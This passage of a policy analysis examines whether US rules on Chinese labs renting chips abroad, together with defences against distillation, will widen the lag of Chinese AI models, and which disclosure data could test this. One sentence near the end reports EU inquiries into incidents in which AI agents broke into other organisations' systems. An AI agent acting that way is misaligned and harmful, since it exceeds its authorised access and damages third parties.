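| TSMC dies | Gone by about June 2026 (Patel and colleagues) | No public count |
| HBM | Short by the end of 2025 (Patel and colleagues); enough for "the next few years" (RAND) | Estimates of Huawei's 2026 output suggest a shortage |

Patel and colleagues' date for when the memory runs out looks slightly early on their own figures. They estimate that Huawei made 1.3 million Ascend chips over 2024 and 2025. Even if each chip used eight stacks of memory, Huawei would have used 10.5 million stacks, leaving 2.5 million for 2026 unless other Chinese chip designers took them.

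Their forecast has still held up better than RAND's. They expected Chinese memory makers to supply enough HBM for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs in 2026, and Huawei to make fewer than a million Ascend chips in total. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, a think tank, cites an IFP estimate that Huawei would produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 B300s that year. RAND treats three 910Cs as equivalent to one Nvidia B200, which is about as fast as a B300 for this purpose, so IFP's range equals roughly 190,000 to 480,000 Ascend 910Cs. But IFP's estimate is not a count of finished chips, and it may rest on the same analysis of the memory supply as their forecast.

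RAND also expected China to match American models during 2025. That November, the best Chinese model was about 9 points behind on the ECI.

If the dies and the foreign memory ran out around mid-2026, the defence that the controls have not yet taken full effect gets much weaker for models that labs develop in 2027.

### What the rule covers

Chinese companies rented chips abroad partly because they could not easily buy them there. Since November 2023, even their foreign subsidiaries have needed a licence to obtain advanced chips, a requirement that BIS reaffirmed in May 2026, according to *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026). Renting chips from a foreign owner, however, was mostly legal. People in the data-centre business told the Chinese magazine Caijing (2026) that many AI companies had settled on training their models abroad and running them in China.

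BIS (2026) describes the new rule, which took effect on 19 November, as a way to stop companies from using remote computing to get around existing restrictions. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that a supplier now needs a licence if it knows a data centre will use its chips to provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China. The requirement applies worldwide.

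The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. An H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second and so counts as about 15,800 units. The threshold is therefore

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s,

or a few hundred B300s. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips of the H100's speed, so a run like that would be well over the limit. But the reinforcement learning runs of Khatri and colleagues typically used 80 chips, so a lab could still do small experiments abroad. The rule counts linked data centres as one, which prevents an operator from splitting a large cluster on paper. A lab could rent small clusters at unconnected sites, but these would be of little use for a large training run, in which the chips have to exchange data constantly.

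Data centres that already served Chinese customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". An operator that doesn't expect to need more American chips might accept that risk and keep its customers, so access may not end everywhere on the same day.

Exporters also need licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient is an American company (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). The rule on remote access exempts systems that recommend products or videos. A company such as ByteDance might therefore keep some chips abroad for recommendations and free others for its language models.

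By one estimate, Chinese companies had 670,000 B300-equivalents abroad, equal to about 1.7 million H100s and about a third of all the compute they could use. ServerNews (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, gives a lower figure of 1 million H100-equivalents for 2026 and a forecast, made before the rule, of 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The one-third share is rough because cloud companies don't publish what they rent to Chinese customers, and *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* could only place the total between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents.

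With effective compute growing fivefold a year, a lab that loses a third of its compute is set back three months, and one that loses half is set back five. If labs mostly train abroad and serve customers at home, they could lose well over a third of their training compute.

### Too early for an effect

On 18 November, Martin Lau warned that Tencent's next Hunyuan model would take longer to train. "It sets everyone back in China," he added, according to Ganglani. The rule took effect the next day, and existing services had another three months, so Lau was predicting a delay rather than reporting one. Tencent had also just released Hunyuan's fourth version. Unless it had already set a date for the next one, nobody can measure the delay.

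Tencent's actions are slightly better evidence. It has withdrawn from some prepaid compute contracts, according to *小微日活3000万* (roughly, "Xiaowei reaches 30 million daily users") by the Chinese blogger 卫夕指北 (2026). A company that wants more chips would be unlikely to do this unless it expected to lose access to them. Tencent does not seem to be cutting its compute spending overall, since Caixin's *腾讯投入AI拉低利润 算力投入持续至2028年* ("AI spending lowers Tencent's profit; compute investment to continue to 2028", 2026) reports that it plans to keep investing until 2028.

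But Tencent also substantially cut spending on its Yuanbao chatbot after the app did worse than the company had hoped, according to TechNode's *Tencent cuts Yuanbao spending after AI app falls short of expectations* (2026). If the next Hunyuan model is late, disappointing demand will be another possible reason.

Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said on 19 November that cloud revenue growth could slow from 53% in the latest quarter to between 30% and 45%, before returning to 50% or more by 2028. Alibaba may also lower its target of more than 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity by 2032, according to another Caixin report. These are forecasts too, and they concern sales more than the quality of Alibaba's models. Wu said it was too early to know how the rule would affect the Qwen models. Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max the same week, as Chan Ho-him notes, so the rule cannot have affected its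 training.

The two companies' statements are hard to reconcile. Tencent said its cloud business would not suffer, because it mainly runs finished models and can do so on a "surprisingly limited number" of Chinese chips. If the same were true of Alibaba, its cloud growth should not slow much either. Perhaps Alibaba rents out more chips for training or had planned more of its growth abroad.

Still, two rich companies expect to have trouble replacing what they lose. That favours the compute explanation over the capital explanation, but only modestly, because both companies benefit from blaming Washington for disappointing results and Alibaba also has its own Chinese chips to promote.

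A third sign is harder to date. *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (EconoTimes, 2026) relays reporting, cited by Bloomberg Technology, that Zhipu has delayed its next model because of the restrictions. The delay could be a real effect even this soon, because some suppliers acted before the government did. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that by 9 November Nvidia was limiting how much its partners could rent to Chinese customers, through a 51% quota for everyone else. To confirm the link, Zhipu would have to say which chips it lost.

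### Which labs have most to lose

The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* treats the chip rule and the distillation defences as a single squeeze. Separating their effects requires sorting the labs by how much they depended on rented chips and on copying:

| | Copied American models heavily | Copied little |
|---|---|---|
| Rented many chips abroad | Alibaba, Moonshot | ByteDance, Tencent |
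| Rented few chips abroad | MiniMax, Zhipu | DeepSeek |

Some of these placements are little better than guesses. The percentages below are rough judgements from the public evidence:

| Lab | Chance that it rented heavily | Chance that it copied heavily |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 90% | 25% |
| Tencent | 80% | 40% |
| Alibaba | 80% | 85% |
| Moonshot | 70% | 85% |
| MiniMax | 40% | 90% |
| Zhipu | 30% | 70% |
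| DeepSeek | 20% | 45% |

ByteDance's renting is the best documented. A company filing shows that its Singapore subsidiary had access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200s in Norway (Morales, *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*, 2026). The subsidiary provided 73% of the 2025 revenue of the data centre's British operator, Nscale. Tencent was due to get 6,000 Nvidia GB300s in Indonesia from Nscale, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. Neither deal is large compared with the 130,000 B300-equivalents that leading Chinese developers have on average, so the companies' total renting matters much more than any one contract. Little is public about whether Tencent distils.

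Alibaba was training models in Southeast Asia by November 2025, according to Semafor's *China tech giants move AI training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025). Caijing reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused Moonshot in July of having trained models on GB300s in Thailand.

The start-ups in the bottom row are the hardest to place. Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* found that Chinese start-ups rent from domestic cloud companies and build data centres, which suggests they are less exposed. But Zhipu's reported delay suggests the opposite. DeepSeek has its own chips and has used Huawei's for some training. Anthropic attributed relatively few exchanges to DeepSeek, although the US agencies described distillation as central to DeepSeek's strategy.

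### A worked example

The method is to compare changes in the lag, as in the earlier test of what happens when a researcher changes labs. Each lab's lag is the time since an American model first reached the score of that lab's best model. Suppose the four groups had these average lags in months, all of them invented:

| Group | Late 2026 | Late 2027 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented heavily, copied heavily | 6 | 14 | +8 |
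| Rented heavily, copied little | 8 | 12 | +4 |
| Rented little, copied heavily | 7 | 10 | +3 |
| Rented little, copied little | 9 | 10 | +1 |

The labs that rented little and copied little fell one month further behind, for reasons unrelated to the chip rule or the distillation defences. Those that rented heavily but copied little fell four months further behind, so the chip rule accounts for 4 − 1 = 3 of those months. Those that copied heavily but rented little fell three months further behind, so the distillation defences account for 3 − 1 = 2.

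Adding these to the one month that everyone lost gives six months for labs exposed to both measures, but in the example those labs lost eight. The extra two months would come from losing chips and copying at the same time, since each can partly make up for the loss of the other.

The calculation assumes that the four groups' lags would have changed by the same amount without the two measures. An analyst can partly check this by seeing whether the lags moved together in 2025 and 2026. The assumption may well fail for Tencent, whose new chips and engineers could hide a loss caused by the rule.

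### How large an effect would show

A model released in November 2027 will have spent about nine months in development after the February deadline, long enough for the loss to matter. Whether anyone could detect the effect depends on how much labs' lags normally vary. For ten American reasoning models, from o1-mini to GPT-5.3 Codex, the delay before the first Chinese model matched each one has a standard deviation of 1.7 months. A single lab's lag probably varies more than the lag of the first Chinese lab to catch up, so suppose that each measurement has a typical error of s = 2 months.

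With four labs that rented heavily and three that didn't, and one measurement of each before and after, the typical error in the estimated effect is

s × √(2/4 + 2/3) ≈ 2.2 months.

An effect has to be about twice that, or 4.3 months, to stand out from chance. That assumes every lab is in the right group. By the percentages above, the average chance of having rented heavily is 80% in one group and 30% in the other. The groups then differ by only half as much as they should, the measured effect is half the true one, and the true effect would have to be 8.6 months:

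| | Typical error of 2 months | Typical error of 1 month |
|---|---|---|
| Renting known for every lab | 4.3 | 2.2 |
| Renting as uncertain as above | 8.6 | 4.3 |

If the heavy renters lose half their compute and the others lose a tenth, the compute explanation predicts a difference of about 4.4 months between the two groups. With the information now available, the test would probably miss that difference. It would be barely detectable if analysts knew what each lab had rented, and clearly detectable if they could also measure each lab's lag to within a month. Testing several models from each lab on the same held-out questions would help make the lag measurements more precise.

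Copying should not distort this comparison much. The average chance of having copied heavily is 59% among the heavy renters and 68% among the others, so losing distillation should affect both groups about equally.

### What could defeat the test

The rule may also hurt labs that rented few chips abroad. Start-ups rent chips in China from Alibaba and ByteDance, which could take some back to replace what they lose abroad. Displaced customers would also bid up the price of every advanced chip in China. The labs that rented little abroad would then fall behind too, and comparing the other labs with them would make the rule look harmless. An analyst who sees no difference between the groups should therefore check whether all the labs fell behind together.

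Preparations before the rule cause a similar problem. Chinese companies were trying to reserve capacity abroad by 12 November, according to three unnamed people cited in a Reuters report that Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026) examines. A lab could also have hurried to finish a large training run before February, which would make its next model look unaffected. The "before" measurements should come from models released by October 2026, and the "after" measurements should exclude any model whose main training finished before the deadline.

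Irregular releases can distort the lags by months. A lab's lag grows by a month every month until it releases a better model, then falls. On a fixed date such as 30 November 2027, a lab that is about to release a model therefore looks much further behind than one that has just done so. Measuring each lag on the day of release avoids this, but a lab that has released nothing still needs to be counted, because the rule may be why it hasn't released a model.

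Smuggling could replace much of the lost capacity. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, is two thirds of ServerNews' figure for rented capacity. A researcher quoted by EconoTimes thinks smuggling peaked by mid-2025, but can't tell whether it then fell or became harder to detect. Servers that foreign data centres can no longer rent to Chinese customers would be an obvious new source for smugglers.

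Licences could have the same effect legally. The US government may enforce the controls strictly or relax them in a deal with China, though Rhodium Group thinks something in between is more likely. If the government licensed some data centres to keep serving Alibaba but not ByteDance, the groups in the test would have to change. If it licensed most data centres, there would be little left to test.

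New Chinese chips are less likely to fill the gap by late 2027. Huawei's estimated output for 2026 is 9% to 24% of the 670,000 B300-equivalents that Chinese companies reportedly had abroad. Wu says Alibaba's own chips can already train very large models, but expects production to increase only in 2027 or 2028. If Alibaba is right about its chips, it could recover sooner than other labs that rented heavily, so it would not represent that group well.

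### Predictions for late 2027

Each explanation predicts a different pattern, provided that most of the rented capacity does disappear in February:

| Explanation | Labs that rented heavily, compared with the others | Best Chinese model |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Fall about 4 months further behind | Lag grows by about 3 months, more if training was mostly abroad |
| Talent | No clear difference | Lag hardly changes |
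| Capital | Rich ones keep pace by buying other chips; poor ones fall behind | Lag hardly changes |
| Diffusion | No clear difference | Lag stays at about 4 to 9 months |
| Distillation | No clear difference; labs that copied heavily fall behind | Lag grows by up to 8 months if the defences hold |

The capital explanation's prediction depends on other chips being for sale. If the price of a B300 in China keeps rising and rich labs fall behind while still unable to get enough chips, that would be evidence against the explanation.

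The compute and distillation explanations' predictions differ most for ByteDance, which probably rented many chips and reportedly distilled little. If it falls well behind MiniMax, which distilled heavily but may have rented few chips, chips are the more likely cause. If ByteDance loses its rented chips and still gains on MiniMax, the loss of distillation probably matters more. With only two labs to compare, even a large change should make one explanation more likely without settling the question.

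## Who holds the missing data and how it could be obtained

If analysts knew which labs had rented many chips abroad, they could detect an effect of the November rule as small as 4.3 months, compared with 8.6 months now. The data-centre operators know who their customers are, and some will have to tell the US government by February. Someone outside the Chinese labs also has, or could get, much of the other missing evidence.

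The table sorts the evidence into data that anyone can collect now, data that its holder could release, and data known only inside Chinese companies. The delays listed are rough estimates.

| Figure | Group | Holder | Route | Likely delay | Main way it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores on private tests | Public now | Anyone who downloads the model | Rent chips and run it | Weeks | A faulty set-up lowers scores |
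| Chip prices in China | Public now | Dealers | Collect quotes every month | Days | Asking prices may not be sale prices |
| Speed and price at each host | Public now | Hosting companies | Send timed requests | Weeks | Prices include unknown margins |
| Staff and their careers | Public now | Labs and their employees | Compare author lists and job adverts | Months | Lists don't show who mattered most |
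| Size of data centres | Public now | Satellite companies | Buy images | Weeks | Images don't show the tenant |
| Chips rented abroad | Could be released | Data-centre operators, then BIS | Licence applications | From February 2027 | Operators that drop Chinese customers needn't apply |
| Suspected distillation | Could be released | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | Audit or congressional request | Months | Companies count only what they detect |
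| Total training compute | Could be released | Developers, then the EU's AI Office | EU documentation | A year or more | The total leaves out failed experiments |
| Copied outputs in training data | Inside companies | Developers | Whistleblower or leak | Unpredictable | The source may have a motive |
| Chip orders refused or cancelled | Inside companies | Developers | Leak or stock-market filing | Years | Companies choose what to explain |

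### What the EU can ask for

The EU's AI Act has the widest reach of any disclosure law that applies to Chinese models. It covers any developer, wherever it is based, that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, even if only for download, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. As a rule of thumb, a model that can generate language counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP. DeepSeek's V4-Flash, a small model, took 25 times that much compute to train.

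The text of the law in *AI Act Documents* requires developers to keep technical documents on each model, including the number of operations used in training, the training time and the energy consumed. Together, these three figures would make compute harder to hide. DeepSeek reported 2.66 million chip-hours for V3's pre-training. Assuming each chip used about 1 kilowatt including cooling, the run used about 2.7 gigawatt-hours. An energy figure twice as high would suggest that DeepSeek had left out half of the chip-hours. In *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a report for the Commission, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) discuss such cross-checks, whistleblower protection and monitoring of large clusters.

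The public doesn't see these documents. Developers give them to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, only when it asks, and the Office has to keep them confidential.

Many Chinese developers don't have to keep the technical documentation required by the EU AI Act. The law exempts models released under a free and open-source licence, unless they pose "systemic risk", which it presumes for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Exempt developers still have to publish a summary of their training data. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, puts Alibaba's Qwen3-Max above the threshold, at 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Kimi K3 would also pass it if it were trained on 16 trillion tokens, about half as many as DeepSeek used for V4-Pro.

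| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Technical documents required | EU summary listed by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 1.5 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Kimi K3 | 1.0–2.1 × 10^25, depending on tokens | Very likely | No |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 9.7 × 10^24 for pre-training | Unclear | Yes |
| GLM-4.7 | 4.4 × 10^24 | Probably not | No |

V4-Pro's pre-training took 3% less compute than the threshold, so the model's status depends on how DeepSeek counts the rest. In its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) tells developers to include fine-tuning and the generation of unpublished synthetic data, but lets them leave out the training of any "parent" model that they then distil into the final one. DeepSeek merged V4's specialist models by distillation, so it may not have to count the reinforcement learning used to train them.

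A developer can also lose the exemption through its licence. The Commission doesn't treat a licence as open-source if large users need extra permission or if some uses require a separate commercial agreement. Some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separately, according to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which investigated American companies' use of Chinese models. Zhipu or MiniMax could therefore come under the documentation duty without training a larger model. Other models could be freed from that duty if the threshold rises. The Commission must update the threshold as technology develops, as the law firm Pinsent Masons notes, and doubling it would probably free V4-Pro and might free Kimi K3.

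Even complete documents would answer only some of the questions about the lag. Developers don't have to count failed experiments, which take much of a lab's compute, or the training of an American model whose outputs they copied. The total should include most reinforcement learning, which technical reports usually leave out, but the Commission accepts an error of 30%. Suppose DeepSeek reported 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP for V4-Pro. Subtracting pre-training would leave 5.3 × 10^24 for everything else. The permitted error on the total is 4.5 × 10^24, so the true remainder could be from 0.8 to 9.8 × 10^24.

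### The summaries and their enforcement

The public summaries contain much less. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the summaries, they give the amount of training data only in broad ranges. These ranges are too broad for estimating compute. The summaries also have fields for synthetic data, where a developer could in principle disclose distillation, but one that had used Claude without permission is unlikely to do so.

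Researchers at Trinity College Dublin grade developers' public summaries of training content, using a method described in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026). In early August they could find only one from a Chinese developer, MiniMax (AI Accountability Lab, *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). By December the lab's tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, also listed summaries from DeepSeek, ByteDance and Tencent, but none from Alibaba, Moonshot or Zhipu. DeepSeek's summary got a D+ for both transparency and usefulness. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra did little better, with a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness.

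Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of systemic-risk models. The companies publicly known to have received requests are American. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, says those requests concerned incidents in which AI agents broke into other organisations' systems.

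The office is unlikely to make Chinese training compute its next priority. Its safety unit has only about 40 people, according to a New York Times report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). The office also prefers talking with companies to using its formal powers, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*. Developers of models released before August 2025, such as V3 and R1, have until August 2027 to comply.

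Evidence about Kimi K3's training compute could become public sooner. The law requires the European Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models, and *Article 52* lets it add a model that the developer didn't report. If Kimi K3 appeared on the list, outsiders would have good reason to think its training had passed 10^25 FLOP.

### Licence applications

The US government will probably learn about rented chips sooner. Operators that want to keep large Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, and they will presumably have to state in their applications who those customers are and how much compute each one uses. BIS normally keeps applications confidential, but Congress can ask for them.

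Researchers could sort labs into heavy and light renters without seeing the contracts if they knew whether each lab had rented more than, say, 20,000 B300-equivalents. BIS is accepting public comments on the rule until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster, so researchers could submit comments asking for figures in such bands.

The applications will still undercount rentals to Chinese customers, because operators that drop those customers won't need to apply and rentals below the rule's threshold need no licence. BIS has also made claims about the legal status of earlier rentals, which Morrison Foerster calls contestable. An operator that fears a penalty for those rentals has a reason to say as little as possible about them.

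### Logs of suspected copying

American labs' monthly counts of suspected exchanges would be more useful if each lab used the same counting method every month. Anthropic could apply its current detection method to its old logs to show how much of the apparent twelvefold rise in copying was real. US agencies date the copying to at least 2024, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have ‘Systematically’ Siphoned AI Models* (2026), so Anthropic would need to search logs from that far back, if they still exist.

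Congress could ask for the counts. In a seven-month investigation of Chinese models, two House committees requested documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and the company behind the coding tool Cursor, and consulted American AI developers. But they put some findings in a classified annex, and might do the same with the logs.

China's internet regulator may soon also have records of what DeepSeek and Moonshot sent to Claude. *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (Stan, 2026) reports that the regulator is investigating whether data from the two labs reached Anthropic, which would require establishing what they sent. Those records would be a useful check on Anthropic's accusations, but the regulator has little reason to publish evidence that supports them.

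### Satellite images and electricity

Analysts can estimate how much electricity a data centre can use from satellite images of its buildings, cooling equipment and power connections, but the images reveal little about which chips it holds. If a B300 chip needs 2 kilowatts including cooling and networking (a rough assumption), a 100-megawatt site could hold 50,000 of them. If the site used Chinese chips that needed three times as much power for the same work, it would have the capacity of only about 17,000 B300s.

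They also can't show whether the tenant is Moonshot or a bank. Job adverts sometimes help. DeepSeek, for example, has advertised for data-centre staff in Inner Mongolia. Electricity bills would show whether a site was busy or idle. Luong reports that Inner Mongolia, Gansu and Guizhou have offered to cut cloud companies' power bills by up to half, so officials there presumably know how much electricity the subsidised sites use, but they are unlikely to share the figures with foreign researchers.

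### What outsiders can do without permission

Private tests of open-weight models are cheap compared with what they can reveal. V4-Pro fits on a server with eight B300s. At November's rent of $7.19 per chip-hour, a week on one costs

8 × 168 × $7.19 ≈ $9,700.

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and would need two such servers at one byte per parameter. Writing good questions that no developer has seen will cost more than the chips.

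Measuring speed costs even less. Sending one request to each of 20 hosts every hour for four weeks takes 13,440 requests. At 1,000 output tokens per request and about $4 per million output tokens, this would cost around $54.

Author lists take more work. Comparing the lists in a lab's successive technical reports shows who has joined and who has probably left. The main difficulty is that many Chinese researchers have the same name in the Latin alphabet, so a program that matches names will treat different people as one.

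Job adverts can show what a lab is short of. Wu, Denain and Ho (2026), in *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*, found that Chinese labs asked for an average of 1.6 years' experience and American ones for 5.5. Among adverts that gave a number, the averages were 3.4 and 5.5 years. This fits the talent explanation, since recent graduates can't bring unwritten know-how from a previous employer. It also fits a deliberate preference for graduates, whom Chinese universities and the government encourage companies to hire. The adverts contained nothing about renting chips abroad, so they can't replace the licence records.

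### Who gains from a wrong number?

Chinese developers have several reasons to understate training compute. A low figure makes them look efficient and helps conceal chips they weren't supposed to have. Since 2025 it can also keep an open model below the EU threshold. Outsiders calculated V4-Pro's training compute from parameter and token counts that DeepSeek published. The result is just under the threshold, which might look suspicious, but DeepSeek may not have been aiming for any particular total.

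A report that goes against the developer's interest is therefore more informative. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab that used little compute has a 0.9 probability of reporting a low figure, and a lab that used a lot has a 0.5 probability. A low report then favours low compute by only 1.8 to 1, while a high report favours high compute by 5 to 1, because few labs would overstate their compute.

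A lab that depends on state funds and subsidised compute, as the House committee says leading Chinese developers do, has a reason to exaggerate shortages, since doing so may get it more of both. It may also exaggerate its use of Chinese chips, because its government wants it to buy them. American companies and officials gain from high estimates of distillation, which support the case for tighter rules.

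### Thinner technical reports

DeepSeek disclosed V3's active parameters, training tokens and chip-hours. For V4 it disclosed parameters and tokens, but outsiders had to estimate the chip-hours. For Kimi K3 they have had to guess the tokens as well. This suggests a trend toward less disclosure about compute, though three reports from two companies are weak evidence.

DeepSeek has never said much about its data. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* gave it a score of zero on disclosing how it acquires training data. In the V4 model card, DeepSeek describes one of its two main kinds of pre-training data only as publicly available information on the internet.

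China's own export controls may reduce disclosure further. In October its government proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases. That exemption wouldn't cover a training method that a lab has not yet described, so a cautious lab might leave it out of its next report. A developer could also cite Chinese law as a reason not to send documents to the AI Office. The lawyer 张颖 (2026), in *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (roughly, "The EU's 'conditional need'"), describes a similar conflict over the EU's voluntary code on labelling AI-generated content, which no Chinese model developer had signed by August.

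### Which data to get first

The ranking below weighs how well each kind of data would separate the explanations against the effort of getting it:

| Rank | Data | What they would help separate | Value | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Monthly chip prices in China and abroad | Compute from capital | Medium | Very low |
| 2 | Private tests at equal thinking budgets | Compute or capital from distillation | Medium | Low |
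| 3 | Chips each lab rented abroad | Compute from the other four | High | Medium |
| 4 | Monthly suspected exchanges for each lab | Distillation from the other four | High | Medium to high |
| 5 | Total training compute, including reinforcement learning | Compute or capital from talent or diffusion | High | High |
| 6 | Author lists and job adverts | Talent from diffusion | Low to medium | Medium |
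| 7 | Speed and price at each host | Too few chips from weak chips | Low | Very low |
| 8 | Satellite images | Busy data centres from idle ones | Low | Medium |

Chip prices come first because they are the only easily obtained evidence that distinguishes the compute explanation from the capital explanation. Prices from completed sales would be better than the dealers' quotes available now. The rental records would be more useful than anything above them in the table, but BIS or Congress has to agree to release them. Obtaining them is also more urgent than obtaining the logs, because operators that stop serving Chinese customers in February may not keep detailed usage records for long.

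The most valuable data are probably in the purchasing records of a lab that has recently raised a lot of money. DeepSeek's records would show how many chips it tried to buy, at what price, and whether the seller ran out or DeepSeek decided they cost too much. Outsiders have no dependable way to get such records. An employee could use the AI Office's new whistleblower tool, which Mätzler mentions, but it is meant for reporting breaches of EU law, which would not include a failure to buy enough chips. A stock-market listing is a more likely source, since a company selling shares has to explain what limits its growth.
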